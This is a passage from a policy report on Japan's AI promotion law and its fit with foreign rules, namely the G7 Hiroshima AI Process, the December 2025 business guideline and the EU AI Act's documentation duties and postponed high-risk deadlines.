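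The group calls the penalties "indirect", because a provider would not face punishment merely for neglecting its safety measures. At the first meeting, members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct punishment for some conduct. 日本時事新聞 reported that the outline does not give the size of the penalties or the performance level at which the duties would begin.

The outline covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and terrorism, as well as AI that could behave unexpectedly and cause serious disruption. The group considered a general law on all AI risks inappropriate and left other problems to existing laws and guidelines. The voice-copying app and an app that makes sexual deepfakes would therefore probably fall outside the new rules. If their foreign providers ignored the government, it would still have only the powers the Diet gave it in 2025.

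## Would Japan's law fit with rules abroad?

A Japanese company that sells AI in several countries has to follow each one's rules, whatever the Diet decides. The government wanted to make this easier through interoperability, which lets a company that meets one country's AI rules meet another's without starting again. Press and party reports of the committee debates mostly cover penalties, sexual images and weapons, so this section draws the ministers' position on foreign rules from official papers and statements made outside the Diet.

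In August 2024, Prime Minister Kishida Fumio made interoperability and conformity with international guidelines one of four principles for AI legislation. Kudo Fumiko (2024), an Osaka University researcher on the Study Group, quoted the principles to its members that December. Kishida's successor, Ishiba Shigeru, told the Strategy Council in December 2024 that Japan's AI legal system would be "a model for the world", according to Ichikawa (2025) in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. The Cabinet Office kept the phrase in its summary of the Act, explaining that Japan would follow international guidelines and combine innovation with risk management.

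Following guidelines and being a model sound like opposite aims, but Japan had led the drafting of the guidelines it meant to follow.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit. By December they had agreed on guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should test for risks before release, secure their models, and publish what the systems can and cannot do.

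In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 worked on a way to monitor whether developers followed the code, according to the communications ministry's account (2025). In the resulting reporting framework, developers describe their own practices by answering a common set of questions. It opened in February 2025, the month the cabinet approved the bill. By that December, 24 organisations had answered, according to the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025).

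The bill connected Japanese companies to this process through its Article 13 guideline. Under the plan in Kiuchi's July 2025 slides, the state bases a guideline on the Hiroshima AI Process, and businesses cooperate. A developer could describe its testing once and show the same account to customers in Japan and Canada. This works best between countries that rely on voluntary rules. In 2024, for instance, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a comparison of the government's business guidelines with the voluntary risk framework of the American standards agency, NIST.

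Sixty countries and regions had joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group by December 2025, and the Foreign Ministry later put the number at about 70. But members only endorse the spirit of the process and don't have to pass any law. The EU helped write the process's code of conduct as a participant in the G7 while it was negotiating the AI Act. The group's size therefore shows wide support for the norms, but it is little evidence of whether other countries see a law without penalties as a model.

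Ichikawa attributes the strategy to Japan's limited power. The United States can set standards through its companies, and the EU can promote its standards internationally. Japan can do neither, so it seeks agreement on core principles while leaving each country's rules alone. As the only Asian member of the G7, it can also reassure countries that fear a Western bias. In Ichikawa's view, the government cares more about interoperability than about reducing AI's risks at home.

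One episode supports that harsh judgement. In February 2024 an LDP team outlined a bill that would have made developers of advanced AI notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa thinks the team was responding less to danger in Japan than to the risk that Japan would be criticised for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. At the time, both the EU and the United States were considering rules for such models. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's AI policies, and *ARC Watching* (March 2025), a bulletin from the Asahi Kasei group, concluded that coordinating regulation internationally would become difficult. If the LDP's motive was to keep up with foreign rules, the American reversal removed much of the pressure a month before the AI promotion bill reached the Diet.

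### What the December 2025 guideline asks of businesses

At the meeting where the headquarters adopted the guideline, communications minister Hayashi Yoshimasa said the accompanying basic plan included leading international rule-making through the Hiroshima AI Process.

The public had seven days to comment on the draft. The Japan Association of New Economy (2025), a business federation, supported the voluntary approach but objected that the government could not properly gather industry's views in a week, and asked for about a month. The complaint is fair, because a government that relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily needs to know what they can do.

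The guideline sets no single standard of appropriate conduct. It lists ten elements to consider, such as safety, fairness, transparency and human involvement in final decisions, and leaves each organisation to act according to its size, its role and the risks of its AI. Companies that develop or provide AI, including foreign ones, should pay particular attention to five matters:

- They should set up a process, involving management, for finding and handling risks from design through to use.
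- They should explain the origin of training data and outputs within reasonable limits, and tell users how the AI works, where it is unreliable and what they must not do with it.
- They should assess how criminals could misuse the AI, and use current techniques to reduce false, biased or harmful output. They should also develop ways of identifying AI-generated material, such as watermarks, and use them where necessary.
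- They should plan in advance how to keep a service running, or restore it, after a failure.
- They should keep talking to the owners of data, including copyright holders. Companies whose AI has a large social impact should also try to find ways of sharing the benefits with them.

The notes are more specific in places. The headquarters expects companies to sincerely consider and discuss requests to disclose training data that is a trade secret. It calls a combination of internal and independent external testing desirable. It also suggests that companies use the Hiroshima reporting framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It says that publicising this work could give them a competitive advantage.

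But companies first have to hear about the guideline. In March 2026 the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to send it to members. Ichikawa warns that government guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized businesses. Those businesses are also the least likely to have staff who follow the G7.

### Selling into the EU

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It can also apply to a company outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU. If a Japanese company sells an employer in Germany software that ranks job applicants, it therefore has to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems once they start to apply. It must also appoint a representative in the EU.

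One of those duties is to write technical documentation, which an authority can use to check whether the product complies. The table compares this duty with what the maker would do under the Japanese guideline.

| | EU technical documentation for a high-risk system | Japanese guideline |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the sale, with updates afterwards | No fixed time |
| What | A set list, including the design, training data, test results, human oversight and risk management | A process for managing risk, and explanations of data and outputs within reasonable limits |
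| For whom | Authorities that ask for it | Users, data owners and others affected |
| How long the maker keeps it | Ten years after the product goes on the market | No set period |
| If the maker does not do it | The authority can order a correction or withdrawal and seek a fine | No legal consequence |

In the Japanese guideline, the headquarters suggests that companies warn users against behaviour that could lead to unfair discrimination in hiring. The maker of a hiring tool could follow this by telling employers not to reject people on the tool's score alone. In the EU, the maker would also have to record how it tested the tool for bias, what data it used and what the results were.

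A maker that has assessed risks and tested its product carefully in Japan will already have much of the material for the file the EU requires. It still has to find the gaps, write the file and complete the conformity assessment before the sale. Neither a report under the Hiroshima framework nor a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 counts as proof of compliance. The EU presumes that a product complies only if its maker follows standards that the EU has recognised for that purpose.

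Separate EU duties for general-purpose models can apply to Japanese companies that never thought of themselves as model developers. 東京カレッジ (2025), the University of Tokyo's Tokyo College, explained this at a seminar on 12 May 2025, four days before the upper house took up the bill. A company that fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further for its own purpose, might count as the provider of a new one. In July the European Commission said this would broadly require the extra training to use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Few companies that adapt a large foreign model will reach that threshold.

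EU law may more often affect Japanese firms indirectly. Suppose a software firm in Osaka builds part of a model for a French client. The client must keep technical documentation for the authorities, so it asks the firm for records of the training data and methods. Tokyo College (東京カレッジ) expected such requests. The firm may have no duty of its own under EU law, but it could lose the contract if it kept no records.

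The one voluntary code that the EU accepts as a way for model providers to show compliance is its own Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. People outside the EU could apply until August 2024 to help draft it, but Tokyo College (東京カレッジ) could tentatively name only three participants from Japan, one of them Kudo. Despite its leading role in the Hiroshima AI Process, Japan thus had little presence in drafting the code that matters more for access to the European market.

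From December 2024 to July 2025, the University of Tokyo held seminars on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU law, with support from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute. Meanwhile, the Diet was debating a law without comparable rules. Helping companies prepare was sensible, and it suggests that officials did not expect interoperability to remove the need for separate preparation.

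Companies also face different rules outside Europe. In March 2026 AIQMI (2026), a Japanese initiative on AI quality, was sorting the laws, guidelines and standards that companies need to consult in each region. It described the United States as a complicated mix of federal policy and state laws, and listed binding Chinese rules on generative AI and on labelling its output. It was still preparing its tables for the EU and the United States.

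### Whether a flexible law makes it easier to align later

Supporters of the Act can answer that this is a reason to wait. Rules abroad are still changing, and a country without detailed rules of its own can adjust once it knows which foreign approach has worked. The cabinet has promised continuous review, which would allow such adjustments. One Asia Lawyers advises companies to watch global norms as well as domestic ones.

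Copying the EU AI Act would also have helped exporters only partly, because the EU has no procedure for declaring another country's AI law equivalent and exempting its companies. Even under an identical Japanese law, the maker of the hiring tool would have had to go through the European procedure. It could have reused far more of the work it did to comply in Japan, but a company that sells only in Japan would have had to do the same work without gaining access to Europe.

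In 2019 the EU recognised Japan's protection of personal data as adequate, which makes it easier for companies to transfer data from the EU to Japan. To get this decision, Japan adopted supplementary rules that its data protection authority could enforce. If the EU offered something similar for AI, Japan would probably need binding obligations to qualify. The present Act lets the Diet add them later, but the guideline could not take their place.

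The government can wait to align with the EU, but exporters have to meet the EU's deadlines whether or not Japan has decided. The government is also not currently moving toward the EU's rules on hiring tools. The Cabinet Office group's November 2026 outline resembles the EU's duties for models with systemic risk but does not cover the high-risk uses, which include hiring.

### The EU's postponement

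The EU has since delayed its rules for high-risk AI. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to sixteen months. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, moved the start date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

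*ARC Watching* (January 2026) called the proposal a concession to large Western technology companies and the American government, which objected that strict rules would hold back innovation. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Both reasons probably played a part. The missing standards were a practical problem because the law requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and makers need to know how to measure it.

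The delay helps the Japanese government's case on timing. Japanese panels had warned that precise rules take time to work out, and the EU had set a date for detailed duties before the standards for meeting them were finished. If the Diet had copied the European dates in 2025, it would have had to amend the law within about a year or subject Japanese companies to duties that their European competitors did not yet face. But the Diet could have avoided this and still imposed binding obligations. Japanese statutes often let the cabinet choose when a provision takes effect, and the Diet could have tied that date to the completion of the standards.

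No maker of a hiring tool has yet had to comply with the EU's high-risk rules, so nobody can measure whether they reduce discrimination or how much they cost. Their postponement is therefore not evidence that risk classification fails, and the EU kept its risk levels and added the ban on nudification apps. Companies' objections show that they expected the duties to be expensive, but those that lobbied for a delay had an interest in making them sound so. The first useful evidence will come after December 2027, when authorities can ask for the files and researchers can compare the tools on sale before and after that date.
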